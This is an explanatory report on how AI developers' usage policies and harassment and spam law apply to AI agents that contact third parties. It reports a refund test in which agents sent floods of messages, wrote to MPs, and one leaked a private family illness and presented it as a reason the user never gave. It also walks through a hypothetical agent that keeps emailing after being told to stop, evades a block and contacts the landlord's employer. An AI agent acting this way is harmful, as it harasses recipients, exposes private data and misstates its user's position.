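# What AI developers' usage policies say about agents that contact other people

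## Which documents set the rules, and whom they bind

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a phone line. Unlike a chatbot that only drafts a letter, an agent can also send it. Agents now write to shops, fill in contact forms and make phone calls for their users, and the people they contact have usually not agreed to anything. General laws, such as those on harassment, marketing messages and personal data, apply to this contact. AI developers add their own rules, chiefly in usage policies. A usage policy is a published list of the uses a developer forbids for its products, and it binds users by contract.

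A driver who needs a new clutch might ask an agent to get a quote from a garage. The agent would open the garage's website, fill in the form with the driver's name, phone number and car, and submit it. OpenAI's help article *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists a similar task among its examples: "Contact businesses for quotes through public forms".

Up to four parties are involved, besides the agent itself. The developer trains the underlying model and publishes the usage policy. A second business, such as the maker of a car-maintenance app, may pay the developer for access to the model, build an agent on it and sell that agent under its own name. The user, here the driver, is the person or business that sets the agent its task, and the agent does the writing. The recipient, here the person at the garage who reads the form, has no agreement with the developer about the contact.

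A garage puts a form on its website because it wants enquiries, so one request is unlikely to bother anyone. But the agent could cause problems in ways the driver may never have thought about. It could send the same request to sixty garages, write again every morning until somebody answers, or carry on after a garage has asked it to stop. Whether a developer forbids any of this depends on which of its rules you read.

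### Four kinds of rule

Usage policies are the broadest of these documents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (Anthropic makes the Claude models), OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) all ban harassment and spam.

A product rule covers a single agent product or feature. For example, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) have a section on "dots", the always-on agents that OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026. According to the *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own.

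Some limits don't need to be in a contract because the developer builds them into the software. On 28 October 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers exchange text messages with their dots. A dot can text only its own user, so it cannot text the garage even if the driver tells it to. This limit covers only texting, not what the dot may do through an app the driver has connected.

Other technical limits are weaker. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm before "sending messages on your behalf". Business customers can turn off some of these confirmations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says that agents that write to a connected app are set to "Always ask" by default, but that with some apps the customer can choose "Never ask" instead. A written rule may then be the only protection the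 recipient has left. Anthropic guards its browser agent partly with classifiers, which are automatic filters for unsafe activity, but its *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that the agent's work on websites "still carries inherent risks".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are model-behaviour documents. They describe how a model should act, so a driver cannot breach them. They matter when the driver's instructions don't cover a situation. For example, if nobody has told the agent what to do when the garage doesn't reply, its next step depends on how the developer trained the model.

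The service that carries the message often has its own rules. The social network X tells account holders that they are "ultimately responsible for third-party applications" they allow to use their accounts. Meta applies its spam rules to posts that people make "either manually or automatically". These rules are between the platform and the account holder, and the AI developer is usually not a party to them. But Anthropic forbids users to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services", so a user whose agent evades a platform's cap on messages also breaks Anthropic's policy.

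### The documents and their dates

Two of the three usage policies changed in November 2026. Anthropic's new version took effect on 12 November, according to a company announcement quoted by Hindustan Times in *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* Some of the changes affect messages to strangers. Anthropic gathered its rules on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, into one section, which covers attempts to hide who is behind a message. It also dropped a blanket ban on personalised targeting of voters, as Business Today reported, but kept the ban on deceptive targeting. A campaign can now, for example, use Claude to prepare voter information in several languages.

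OpenAI's revision took effect on 20 November. The company's summary, *We're updating our Usage Policies*, lists changes to its rules on training rival models, protecting minors, high-stakes uses, national security and intermediaries that give others access to its models. None of the changes concerns contact with third parties. Google last modified its policy on 17 December 2024, before OpenAI had released any of the agent products mentioned here.

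OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a page specifically about agents, and both pages are older than the policies they explain. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026) is dated 16 March 2026, eight months before the current policy took effect. Anthropic first published the article in August 2025, and its *Usage policy update* (2025) describes the guidance as supplementary and "not meant to replace or supersede our Usage Policy". The article offers "non-exhaustive illustrations", so an activity missing from its lists can still break the policy.

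It is less clear whether OpenAI's page still applies. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), last updated on 17 July, applies the general policies to ChatGPT agent and its predecessor, Operator. OpenAI has since withdrawn both products. Its help article *ChatGPT agent* now directs readers to ChatGPT Work, for longer tasks, and to the cloud browser. The 2025 page is still good evidence of how OpenAI interpreted its policies when agents were new. But a rule that appears only there, such as the ban on concealing the role of AI in an interaction, may not apply to current products. The *Service terms*, which OpenAI updated on 13 November 2026, fill part of the gap.

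| Developer | Document | Date | What it covers | Treatment of agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Usage policy | In force 12 November 2026 | Everyone who submits inputs to its products | One clause on users' responsibility, one on disclosure |
| Anthropic | Help article on agents | 16 March 2026 | Examples of how the usage policy applies | Entirely about agents |
| OpenAI | Usage policies | In force 20 November 2026 | All OpenAI services | No clause on agents as such |
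| OpenAI | Service terms | Updated 13 November 2026 | Individual features and products | A section on dots and "agentic features" |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent page | 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT agent and Operator, both withdrawn | Entirely about agents |
| Google | Generative AI policy | 17 December 2024 | Google products that refer to it | None |

### Whom the policies bind

Anthropic's policy applies to "anyone who submits inputs" to its products, and the company calls all of these people users. They include a person who types into the Claude app, a business that reaches Claude through the API (the interface by which other software sends requests to a model), a customer of a cloud provider or reseller, and the end users of any product with Claude inside it. In the garage case, the app company and the driver are both users. The garage is not, because it has accepted no terms, although the definition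 taken literally might include it, since its reply to the agent becomes input to the model.

OpenAI reaches a similar result through several documents. Since October 2025 it has had a single set of usage policies for all its products. An individual who uses ChatGPT also accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which include the *Service terms*. Businesses that use the API accept separate business terms, and the Service terms also require them to ensure that their end users follow OpenAI's API documentation. Google's restrictions apply in the Google products and services "that refer to this policy", so anyone who wants to know whether they govern a particular Google agent has to check that agent's terms first.

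An agent may do something that its user neither requested nor foresaw. Anthropic's policy makes users "responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy" comply with it, including in "actions those agents take through tools, browsers, or connected systems". If the garage's form returns an error message and the agent submits it forty times, the driver cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. But the clause has no rule for dividing responsibility between the app company, which built the agent, and the driver, who arguably deployed it.

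OpenAI's counterpart is in the section of its Service terms on dots: "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Unlike Anthropic in its clause, OpenAI also requires the user to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences, including "reviewing actions and communications". A driver who lets a dot write to garages and never looks at the messages therefore seems to have neglected a duty. It is unclear how closely OpenAI expects users to follow this, because the appeal of an always-on agent is that it keeps working while its user does something else. Another section makes users "solely responsible" for the actions they take through connected apps. OpenAI's example there, a reservation request on a restaurant's website, is close to the driver's request for a quote. Google's policy has no such clause.

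### Why the recipient cannot enforce them

The user owes these duties to the developer. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are "a contract between you and Anthropic" and include the usage policy. OpenAI also describes its terms as an agreement between the user and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. The garage that the agent contacts is not a party to either contract.

As a rule, only the people who made a contract can enforce it, a principle lawyers call privity, but there are exceptions. US courts generally let an outsider sue if the parties intended a promise to benefit that outsider. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider sue if a term purports to benefit them and the contract identifies them by name, class or description, unless the parties meant otherwise. A recipient could try to use these exceptions, and some wording in the policies would help. OpenAI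 places its ban on harassment under the heading "Protect people" and adds that "Everyone has a right to safety and security."

The attempt would probably fail, because "everyone" is a very large class, and a rule that happens to protect the public does not usually give each member of the public a right to sue. The developers can also relax their own rules without asking the garage, so it is not obvious that they have given the garage a right to enforce them. OpenAI may grant exceptions to specific partners, Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for certain government customers, and Google may make exceptions where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

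Even a successful claim would be against the driver, who is the one who promised not to harass anyone. The garage can already sue the driver under the general law if the messages are unlawful. The developer has promised the garage nothing. Anthropic writes that it "may" act against a user whom it suspects of a violation, which leaves the decision with Anthropic. In practice, a recipient can complain to the developer and hope that it agrees.

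### Seven questions to ask of a rule

Because the developer interprets its own policy, the exact wording matters. Under a ban on spam, the developer decides what counts as spam, whereas the user, the recipient and the developer could all check whether the user had kept to a limit of one call a day to the same number. Seven questions illustrate this difference for someone in the garage's position.

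1. Did the recipient ask for the contact? A form on a garage's website invites enquiries about repairs. It does not obviously invite an offer of advertising space.
2. How often may the agent repeat it? One reminder after a week of silence is normal business and ten in a day are not, but most real cases fall somewhere between.
3. What follows a request to stop? Somebody has to record the refusal, and it is worth little if it lapses when the driver gives the agent a new task.
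4. How many people may the agent contact? Sixty garages may each receive one polite message, and none of them can see the other fifty-nine.
5. Must the recipient learn that an AI is writing or calling? The garage might spend less time on a quote if it knew that no person had chosen to write to it.
6. Who approves the message before it goes out? The driver may have read every word of it, or may only see the prices that come back.
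7. Where can the recipient complain? The form shows the driver's name and perhaps the app's, and the garage may have no way of telling which developer's model filled it in.

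## Harassment, and when repeated contact becomes it

Agents are more likely to cause problems through persistent contact, meaning repeated messages or calls to one recipient about the same matter, than through open abuse. A person who has to write every reminder by hand usually gives up after a few, but an agent can keep sending them with no extra effort. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid harassment, but none of them defines it or says how many messages an agent may send, how long it should wait between them, or what it must do when the recipient asks it to stop.

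### How the clauses differ

Two of Anthropic's bans could apply. Users may not "shame, humiliate, intimidate, bully, harass, or celebrate the suffering of individuals", and they may not "coordinate the harassment or intimidation of an individual or group". Neither ban mentions intent, though other parts of the policy do. A neighbouring clause covers products that use deceptive techniques "with the intent of causing emotional harm", and the ban on unmasking anonymous people applies when somebody does it to harass or harm them. So a user can probably break the harassment rule without meaning to. Some of the verbs, such as "humiliate", also depend partly on the effect on the victim.

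Both bans are older than Anthropic's agents. Anthropic used the same words in its June 2024 policy, under the heading "Do Not Create Psychologically or Emotionally Harmful Content". The heading now refers to "Cruel, Abusive, or Psychologically Harmful Conduct". "Conduct" fits persistent contact better than "Content" does, because every email in a long series may be polite and the harm may come only from their number.

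In its help article on agents, Anthropic gives a narrower example under the heading "Scaled Abuse": agents must not "coordinate harassment campaigns across multiple platforms or accounts". An agent that emails one person every day from one account doesn't match this example. The general ban still applies to that agent, but a user who read only the article could easily miss this.

OpenAI mentions harassment only once, in a ban on using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Whether a message is threatening or defamatory depends mainly on its content, but harassment can also depend on how often messages are sent. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it uses the word in that sense.

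Google forbids "generating or distributing content that facilitates" a list of harms, including "Harassment, bullying, intimidation, abuse, or the insulting of others". The rule covers sending an email as well as drafting it, and a single rude email could count as "insulting". Because the rule is about content, it fits repeated polite reminders less well. The fortieth copy of a courteous email arguably facilitates harassment, but nothing is wrong with its content, so Google would have to look at the whole series.

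Meta's 2025 acceptable use policy for Llama 4, a family of models that users can download and run on their own machines, prohibits promoting or inciting harassment as well as engaging in it. Amazon's responsible-AI policy for its cloud services, as it stood in 2025, prohibited harassing people in the same clause as encouraging others to harm them. Neither company specified how many contacts, or how little time between them, would count as harassment.

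| Document | What the rule turns on | Does it cover a polite email sent every day? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Acts against individuals, or coordination | Probably, as harassing an individual |
| Anthropic's article on agents | Coordination across platforms or accounts | It is not among the examples |
| OpenAI's usage policies | The word "harassment", undefined | Probably, if repetition alone can be harassment |
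| Google's generative AI policy | Content that facilitates harassment | Arguably, if Google judges the series and not each email |

Anthropic has more fully explained a different rule, which since 12 November 2026 has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the company said the rule covers extreme cases in which users act cruelly "repeatedly" and "with no discernible purpose". Ordinary frustration, pushback, dark creative themes and testing don't count. The usual consequence, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude is cracking down on abusive users*, is that Claude may end the conversation, after which the user can in most cases start a new one.

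Abuse of Claude has to be repeated and pointless before it breaks the rule. Anthropic's policy has no similar explanation of what counts as harassing a person. Applying the same standard to people would not help much, because most users who have an agent repeatedly contact someone have a purpose, such as getting a refund, a reply or an apology. The difficulty is deciding when that purpose no longer justifies another message.

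### A doubtful phrase on OpenAI's agent page

OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent lists "Bullying, harassment, defamation, or discrimination based on protected attributes" among harmful activities. Protected attributes are characteristics such as race, religion or disability. If "based on protected attributes" applies to the whole list and not only to discrimination, the page forbids harassing a landlord because of her religion but not harassing her about a deposit.

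The grammar allows either reading, and the US Supreme Court has read similar sentences both ways. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), it applied a closing phrase only to the last item in a list of three. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), a case about automated text messages, it applied the closing phrase to both of the verbs before it.

The phrase makes more sense here if it applies only to discrimination. Without it, "discrimination" could mean choosing one plumber over another, whereas a false accusation of theft is defamatory whatever the victim's religion. OpenAI also presents the page as tips for following its usage policies, which forbid harassment with no such limit, and a tip is unlikely to have narrowed the rule it was meant to explain. The ambiguity now matters mainly to people who still use the page to interpret OpenAI's current rules.

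### What the law adds

All three developers also forbid illegal use. Anthropic bans violations of "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction", and Google has a similar clause. OpenAI bans "illicit activities" and warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements". If an agent's messages amount to unlawful harassment, the user has almost certainly broken the developer's policy too, however the developer defines harassment. Courts have worked out in some detail what counts as unlawful harassment.

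In England and Wales the main statute is the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. It forbids a person to pursue a "course of conduct" that they know or ought to know amounts to harassment. When there is one victim, a course of conduct requires conduct on at least two occasions. The Act does not fully define harassment, but the term includes causing alarm or distress. Harassment under the Act is a crime, and the victim can also sue for damages.

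Two emails are therefore the legal minimum for harassment, but they are very rarely enough. In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), the House of Lords said that harassment must be oppressive and unacceptable, not merely unattractive or unreasonable. The Act also excuses conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, which gives creditors some protection. But in *Roberts v Bank of Scotland* (2013), the Court of Appeal upheld damages of £7,500 against a bank that had called, or tried to call, a customer in debt 547 times.

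For users of agents, the important words are "ought to know". A court asks whether a reasonable person with the same information would think the conduct was harassment. A user who never opens the sent folder has less information than one who reads every email, but he knows what he told the agent to do and could have checked how many emails it sent.

In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), a former customer sued for harassment after British Gas spent several months sending her bills and threatening letters for money she didn't owe. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal refused to dismiss her claim, partly because people program computers and enter the information. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent has more freedom than a billing system to decide what it sends. Still, a user who told an agent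 to keep contacting someone until it succeeded would have trouble blaming the software.

California sets a different test. Under section 527.6 of its Code of Civil Procedure, a victim of harassment can ask a court for a restraining order. Unless there was violence or a credible threat of it, the victim must prove a "knowing and willful" course of conduct that was directed at a specific person, seriously alarmed, annoyed or harassed that person, and served no legitimate purpose. The conduct must also have caused that person substantial emotional distress, and must be likely to have done the same to a reasonable person. The statute expressly includes harassing emails.

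Harassment is harder to prove against a user whose agent sent the messages. Where the law requires the user to have acted knowingly, a user who didn't know about the messages can deny having done so, though an English court can ask what he ought to have known. A user who wants his own money back can also point to a legitimate purpose. That purpose doesn't excuse every method, but the victim has to show why this one went too far.

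Neither statute sets a maximum number of messages, but US debt-collection law has limits for phone calls. Regulation F, a federal rule in effect since 30 November 2021, presumes that a debt collector is harassing someone if it calls them more than seven times within seven consecutive days about a particular debt, or calls again within seven days of a telephone conversation about that debt. A collector that stays within both limits is presumed to be calling at a lawful frequency. Either side can rebut the presumption against it. For example, the person called could show that they had already asked the collector to stop.

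The rule covers only consumer debts and, broadly, businesses that collect debts for others, so a shop that chases its own customers is usually outside it. Emails, texts and some calls, such as those that fail to connect, don't count. The general ban on harassment still applies to emails and texts, and each one must include a simple way to opt out. A consumer can also tell a collector in writing to stop all contact. After that, the collector may write only for a few purposes, such as to say that it is ending its efforts or may take a particular legal step.

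These rules help to explain Anthropic's ban on "abusive debt collection", which it now lists as one example of a practice that exploits individuals. In June 2024 Anthropic forbade "abusive or harassing debt collection practices". Dropping "harassing" probably changes little, because the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, the statute behind Regulation F, treats harassment and abuse as one subject, and Anthropic's general ban on harassment remains.

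Anthropic's usage policy doesn't say how many contacts are too many, but for debt collection the law provides a number. Suppose a collection agency builds a calling agent on Claude, and the agent calls a former tenant eight times in a week about unpaid rent. Regulation F presumes that this is unlawful. Unless the agency can rebut the presumption, it has broken Anthropic's ban on illegal use, and it would struggle to explain why eight calls were not abusive.

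### A tenant's deposit, step by step

Most people who use an agent to recover money are not debt collectors, so no such number applies to them. For example, a tenant in Leeds moves out of his flat, and his landlord keeps his £900 deposit without saying why. She works for an insurance firm and rents out only this flat. The tenant connects an agent to his email and tells it to get the money back.

The agent begins with one polite email that gives the address, the date he moved out and the amount. Every policy allows this. The Protection from Harassment Act could not apply, because the agent has contacted the landlord only once. However, an email that called the landlord a thief might count as "insulting" under Google's policy.

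When she doesn't answer, the agent sends a reminder each week. The first reminder is the second occasion of contact, so there may technically be a course of conduct, but nobody would call it oppressive to ask for £900 once a week. No developer's policy explicitly approves weekly reminders, so a user has to infer from the ordinary meaning of "harassment" that they are fine, which is a safe inference here.

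A month later, the agent switches to daily emails, which are still polite. The policies now give the tenant very little help. Anthropic could decide that he is harassing an individual, but it could equally decide that someone owed £900 may keep asking for it even if the emails annoy the recipient. OpenAI could also decide either way. To find a violation, Google would first have to accept that a polite email can be content that facilitates harassment.

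Regulation F doesn't apply to the tenant, but it is a useful comparison. A debt collector who calls once a day stays within its limit of seven calls in seven days, but after discussing the debt by phone, the collector must wait a week before calling again. By analogy, the tenant's daily emails are easier to defend while the landlord ignores them than after she has answered. Even so, US law presumes harassment by professional collectors above seven calls a week, so a tenant has little reason to aim for that rate.

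An agent might well reach this stage without being told to write daily. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* describes a similar case, a test published in October 2026 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Six agents each had to get a refund for a cancelled train journey a week after the claims deadline. The user told them to "keep trying anything you think of" and said she would do nothing herself. None got the money back.

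The six agents varied widely in persistence. xAI's Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 116 of them in the first week, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight in twelve simulated weeks. Together, the six sent 152 messages to the passenger's bank, mostly about an identity check that they could not complete without her. A human customer would probably have realized after the second refusal that further emails about it were pointless.

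The test has clear limits. According to *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026), a Russian report on it, the researchers intercepted every message, a separate AI model wrote the replies, and no real person or company received anything. The system also prompted the agents to continue whenever they finished a run, which may have made them more persistent. Each model had only one attempt, so the figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. But an angry customer might naturally tell an agent to try everything, and at least one agent followed that instruction very literally.

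In Leeds, the landlord finally replies: "Stop writing to me." The agent sends another reminder the next morning.

No developer's harassment clause mentions a recipient's request to stop. Such a request is probably the clearest sign she can give that contact is unwelcome, and the user and the developer can both check whether she made it. Under English law, the next email isn't automatically harassment, but the tenant can no longer easily claim that a reasonable person would have seen nothing wrong, and each further email weakens his position. A California court might still hesitate to find harassment, because he has a legitimate reason to write.

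An absolute duty to stop would go too far, because a landlord shouldn't be able to avoid a debt by refusing messages about it. The tenant may need to warn her that he is going to court, or to reply if she makes an offer. US debt-collection law lets a collector give notice of a legal step after a request to stop. A similar rule for agents would allow one formal letter to the landlord but not the thirty-first reminder. The tenant also has an alternative to sending more email, since private landlords in England must normally protect a deposit in an approved scheme, and these schemes offer free dispute resolution.

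The developers regulate the formal letter more closely than the reminders. OpenAI requires human review before anyone automates a high-stakes step in housing or legal matters, including "submissions" that materially affect a person's rights. An agent would probably break this rule if it filed a court claim without the tenant's review. Anthropic requires a "qualified person" to review legal documents that its models prepare for signing or filing. The tenant's agent would need more supervision to file one claim than to send forty emails, even though the landlord might find the claim easier to deal with.

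The landlord might also block the tenant's address. If the agent then writes from a new account, or finds her on a social network, the case moves closer to Anthropic's example of harassment "across multiple platforms or accounts". The landlord has now refused contact twice, once in words and once by blocking the address, and the agent has worked around her refusal, so the tenant would find it hard to describe the new message as a reminder.

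Finally, the agent looks up the landlord's employer and writes to its personnel department that she has taken a former tenant's money. A single message is not persistent contact with the employer, but the landlord is still the target, and the policies are more useful here than they were for the daily emails. Anthropic's verbs "shame" and "humiliate" describe what such an email is likely to do to her. OpenAI's policy covers the message if it is meant to intimidate her, or if the accusation is false and defamatory. Google's content rule also works better here because the content itself is a problem.

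Privacy rules may also apply. OpenAI doesn't allow users to distribute people's "private or sensitive information without their authorization", and a dispute about money is arguably private. Anthropic's ban on sharing personal information depends on which privacy laws apply. US law generally forbids debt collectors from discussing a debt with the debtor's employer. If the agent first warns the landlord that it will tell her employer unless she pays, it may also be making a threat that OpenAI forbids. Anthropic bans extortion, but whether this counts would depend on the facts, because the tenant is demanding money he believes is his.

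In the English case *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), a man suspected a businessman of fraud and wrote about him for years to the police and other authorities. His suspicions had some basis at first, but he carried on after official investigations found nothing to support them. The Supreme Court held that he was liable for harassment and could no longer claim to be preventing crime, because his belief had stopped being rational. The tenant's complaint is far smaller, but it could also become harassment, even if the first demand was fair.

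Agents in the refund test also contacted people outside the companies that could have paid. Grok sent 50 messages to the office of the passenger's member of parliament, and others to local councillors. Claude Fable 5.1 found a private email about the illness of the passenger's mother and, according to TechRadar, passed the information to five organisations. It also gave the illness as the reason for the late claim, though the passenger had never said so.

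The English harassment statute would apply poorly to some of these messages because it protects individuals, not companies. A bank cannot be the victim, however many emails it gets, though an employee who has to answer them might be. Anthropic's ban on shaming or harassing also refers to "individuals", while its ban on coordination extends to a "group". OpenAI and Google mention no such limit. If many users' agents each write politely to the same bank, they may overwhelm it even though no single user has harassed anyone. Rules on spam are more relevant in that case.

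### Open wording or a fixed limit

The developers have reasons for not setting a numerical limit, which would block some welcome messages and allow some harassment. An agent helping a locksmith find the right door might send seven welcome messages in an hour, while two messages telling a former partner where she went last night can be harassment. Open wording can also cover new products, and Anthropic could apply its sentence from June 2024 to browser agents without changing it.

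Fixed limits are also easy to evade, and users who want to cause trouble would probably be the first to learn them. If Anthropic allowed seven emails a week, an agent could send seven every week for years without breaking the rule. It could also send seven more messages by text, or continue from the account of the tenant's brother. A ban on "harassment" covers all of these tactics without requiring the developer to foresee each one.

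The strongest objection is that ordinary users get no warning. The tenant in Leeds cannot find out from any policy whether daily emails are allowed. This matters more when he uses an agent than when he writes the emails himself, because he may set only the goal and let the agent decide how often to write. In the refund test, models given the same instruction sent anywhere from eight to 187 messages. The test ran each model only once, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that the choice of model can affect the recipient more than anything the user writes.

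A vague rule also gives the developer great freedom in enforcing it. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that it might restrict or end a user's access "if we learn that you have violated" the policy. Anthropic can now act on suspicion alone, though it has added a warning to the possible measures. Suspicion is a low standard when the offence is undefined. OpenAI lets users appeal, but a user accused of harassment would have no published test to base the appeal on.

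Users objected to how Google enforced another rule. The Indian Express reported in *Google bans Antigravity users over OpenClaw activity, cites surge in 'malicious usage'* (2026) that Google had restricted the accounts of people who used its models through OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Users said that they had received no warning or explanation, and that some of them had also lost access to linked services such as Gmail. Varun Mohan, speaking for Google, acknowledged that some had not known they were breaking the terms and promised them a way to regain access. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, complained that Google "just… bans", whereas Anthropic contacts him about problems.

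That dispute was about access to Google's models, and much of the account comes from the people who lost access. It isn't evidence of how often Google punishes harassment. But the users complained that they learned of a rule only when the company enforced it, and this could happen just as easily to someone whose agent sent too many reminders. Two developers might also treat the same forty emails differently, and since neither has published a test for harassment, an outsider could not say which was right.

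A presumption like the one in Regulation F would address many of both sides' concerns. A developer could publish that it will normally treat more than one reminder a week as excessive, and any reminder after a refusal as harassment unless it gives notice of a legal step. The locksmith's messages would be an obvious exception, and the former partner could still complain about two messages. Users would know roughly what was allowed, but those who sent their seven emails a week for years could not rely on the number as a defense, because a presumption can be rebutted.

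The developer would still have to decide what counts as one matter. Regulation F counts calls separately for each debt, so a collector with three of a person's debts can call twenty-one times a week before the presumption of harassment applies. The tenant's agent might be asking the landlord for the deposit, a reference and a parcel that arrived after he left. If the agent sends a weekly reminder about each, the landlord gets three emails a week, and she would probably be as bothered by them as by three emails about one matter.

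## Spam, unsolicited contact and bulk messages

The landlord in Leeds received too many messages from one sender. A spammer may send each person only one message, but sends it to thousands of people. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid spam without defining it, and the word covers three ideas that don't always occur together.

Contact is unsolicited if the recipient neither asked for it nor agreed to it, and it is bulk if someone sends the same or similar messages to many recipients. The content can also be the problem, because it is deceptive or simply because it is advertising. An email that offers fake pills to a million strangers is unsolicited, bulk, deceptive advertising. A bakery's newsletter to 5,000 subscribers is bulk advertising, but the recipients asked for it. A student's letter to a professor she has never met is unsolicited, but it is not bulk, deceptive or advertising.

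Before agents, a person writing to 400 strangers usually had to send them all much the same text, so a large number of messages was a good sign that the sender knew little about the recipients. An agent can look up all 400 and write each a different letter in an afternoon. Whether a ban on "spam" covers those letters depends on which of the three ideas the developer had in mind.

### How the three developers use the word

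Anthropic forbids users from promoting or facilitating "the generation or distribution of spam". The ban covers writing spam as well as sending it, and probably also building a tool for others to send it. The clause is in a section on fraudulent, abusive or predatory practices, just before a ban on scams and phishing. Because the section covers abuse as well as fraud, an honest message could count as spam.

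A separate clause bans using automation "to engage in spammy behavior". It comes under the heading "Do Not Abuse Our Platform", beside rules about creating accounts and evading bans, so it is probably about misuse of Anthropic's own services. If Anthropic also meant it to cover emails to strangers, its scope is unclear, because "spammy" is even vaguer than "spam".

OpenAI's ban covers "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The same line was in the version OpenAI had published by November 2025. The line appears in a paragraph about uses that manipulate or deceive people, exploit their vulnerabilities or interfere with their rights. A user could argue that "spam" in this context means deceptive spam, so sending 400 truthful advertisements is allowed.

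The word "spam" in OpenAI's policy probably covers more than deceptive messages, though users have to infer this. The same line already bans deceit, fraud and scams, so OpenAI would have had little need to add "spam" if it meant only deceptive messages. The paragraph also forbids political campaigning, which can be entirely honest.

Google bans content that facilitates "Spam, phishing, or malware", in a section on the security of its own and other people's services. The grouping suggests that Google sees spam as a threat to email systems and accounts, which would make the number of messages important. But Google doesn't give a number in the clause or say whether consent matters.

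Google's rules for websites also treat attempts to manipulate the AI answers in Google Search as spam, according to Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers*. Such attempts have no recipient. Anthropic puts similar conduct under deceptive campaigns. In September 2026 it reported that an operation linked to a French advertising agency had used Claude to write articles for about 70 websites posing as independent local news outlets. The network had published at least 8,913 articles. Anthropic banned the organisation, although nobody had received an unwanted message.

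The developers have good reason to put spam close to fraud, because criminals often begin with an unsolicited message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write fake job offers and text messages to strangers. One network often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine by replying to their posts about golf. The bans on fraud cover these messages even though the scammers did not send everyone the same text, so the meaning of "spam" matters mainly for honest messages.

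OpenAI once had a more concrete rule about mass-produced text. According to the changelog of its usage policies, OpenAI clarified "the impermissibility of Tweet and Instagram generators" in February 2021. A business could easily tell whether its app generated tweets, but such a rule also stops harmless apps. OpenAI's current policies have no equivalent for commercial messages.

### Companies that define it

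Amazon defines spam in the acceptable use policy of Amazon Web Services, its cloud-computing business. The version in force in 2025 prohibited "unsolicited mass email or other messages, promotions, advertising, or solicitations" and called all of this "spam". Under this definition, a message must be unsolicited and part of a mass mailing, but it need not be deceptive or commercial.

This policy governs Amazon's cloud services, but not its consumer products. Those services include Bedrock, through which businesses can use models from Amazon, Anthropic and others. A business that runs a Claude agent through Bedrock has to follow both Amazon's ban on spam, which defines the term, and Anthropic's, which doesn't.

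Microsoft's definition is similar. In 2025, its Services Agreement, which covers consumer products such as Outlook.com, described spam as "unwanted or unsolicited bulk email" and included postings, contact requests and text messages. The word "unwanted" extends the definition to bulk email that a person signed up for but no longer wants, such as an old newsletter.

Neither company says how many messages count as "mass" or "bulk", and neither addresses messages that an agent has tailored to each recipient. The Spamhaus Project, which publishes lists of spam sources that many email providers block, has a better test for tailored messages. It counts a message as spam if the recipient hasn't given permission and the recipient's "personal identity and context are irrelevant", because the message would suit many other people equally well.

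Under this test, adding the recipient's first name makes no difference, but asking about the method in a professor's latest paper does, because the question would make no sense to anyone else. Agents make the test harder to apply because they can easily open each message with a sentence about the recipient's paper and then offer everyone the same proofreading service. A sensible check is to delete the opening and see whether the rest could go to anybody.

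Google sets numerical thresholds for people who send email to Gmail addresses. Since February 2024, it has treated anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts as a bulk sender. Bulk senders must let recipients unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click. Senders of any size must keep spam reports below 0.3% of their messages. An agent that sends 400 emails is far below the bulk sender threshold, but two spam reports would give it a rate of 0.5%, which is over the limit.

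These rules govern email delivery, and Gmail usually penalizes violations by filtering or rejecting the sender's messages. They don't define "spam" as Google uses it in its AI policy, but they are an example of a company basing a rule on how recipients react, which neither the sender nor the agent controls.

### Scaled abuse

Anthropic's help article on how its policy applies to agents doesn't mention marketing emails. Its examples of "scaled abuse" mostly involve flooding or manipulating online services, though several involve messages.

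Agents must not "Spam government services, emergency systems, or crisis helplines". In this example, "spam" seems to mean sending one recipient more messages than it can handle. Consent can't be the test, because a helpline invites calls from anyone who needs it. Content may not matter much either, since a hundred polite and truthful messages can keep a person in danger waiting.

Government services are a harder case than helplines, because people are entitled to use them and to complain about them. Suppose a resident who opposes a new road has an agent file 200 freedom-of-information requests with the council in a week. The council could probably refuse them as vexatious under British law, and Anthropic could reasonably call them spam. If 200 residents each use an agent to send one objection, the council has just as much to read, but this looks much more like ordinary politics. Anthropic's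 article doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Its usage policy does forbid users from making up residents, or any other fake personas, to mislead people about how widely others hold a view.

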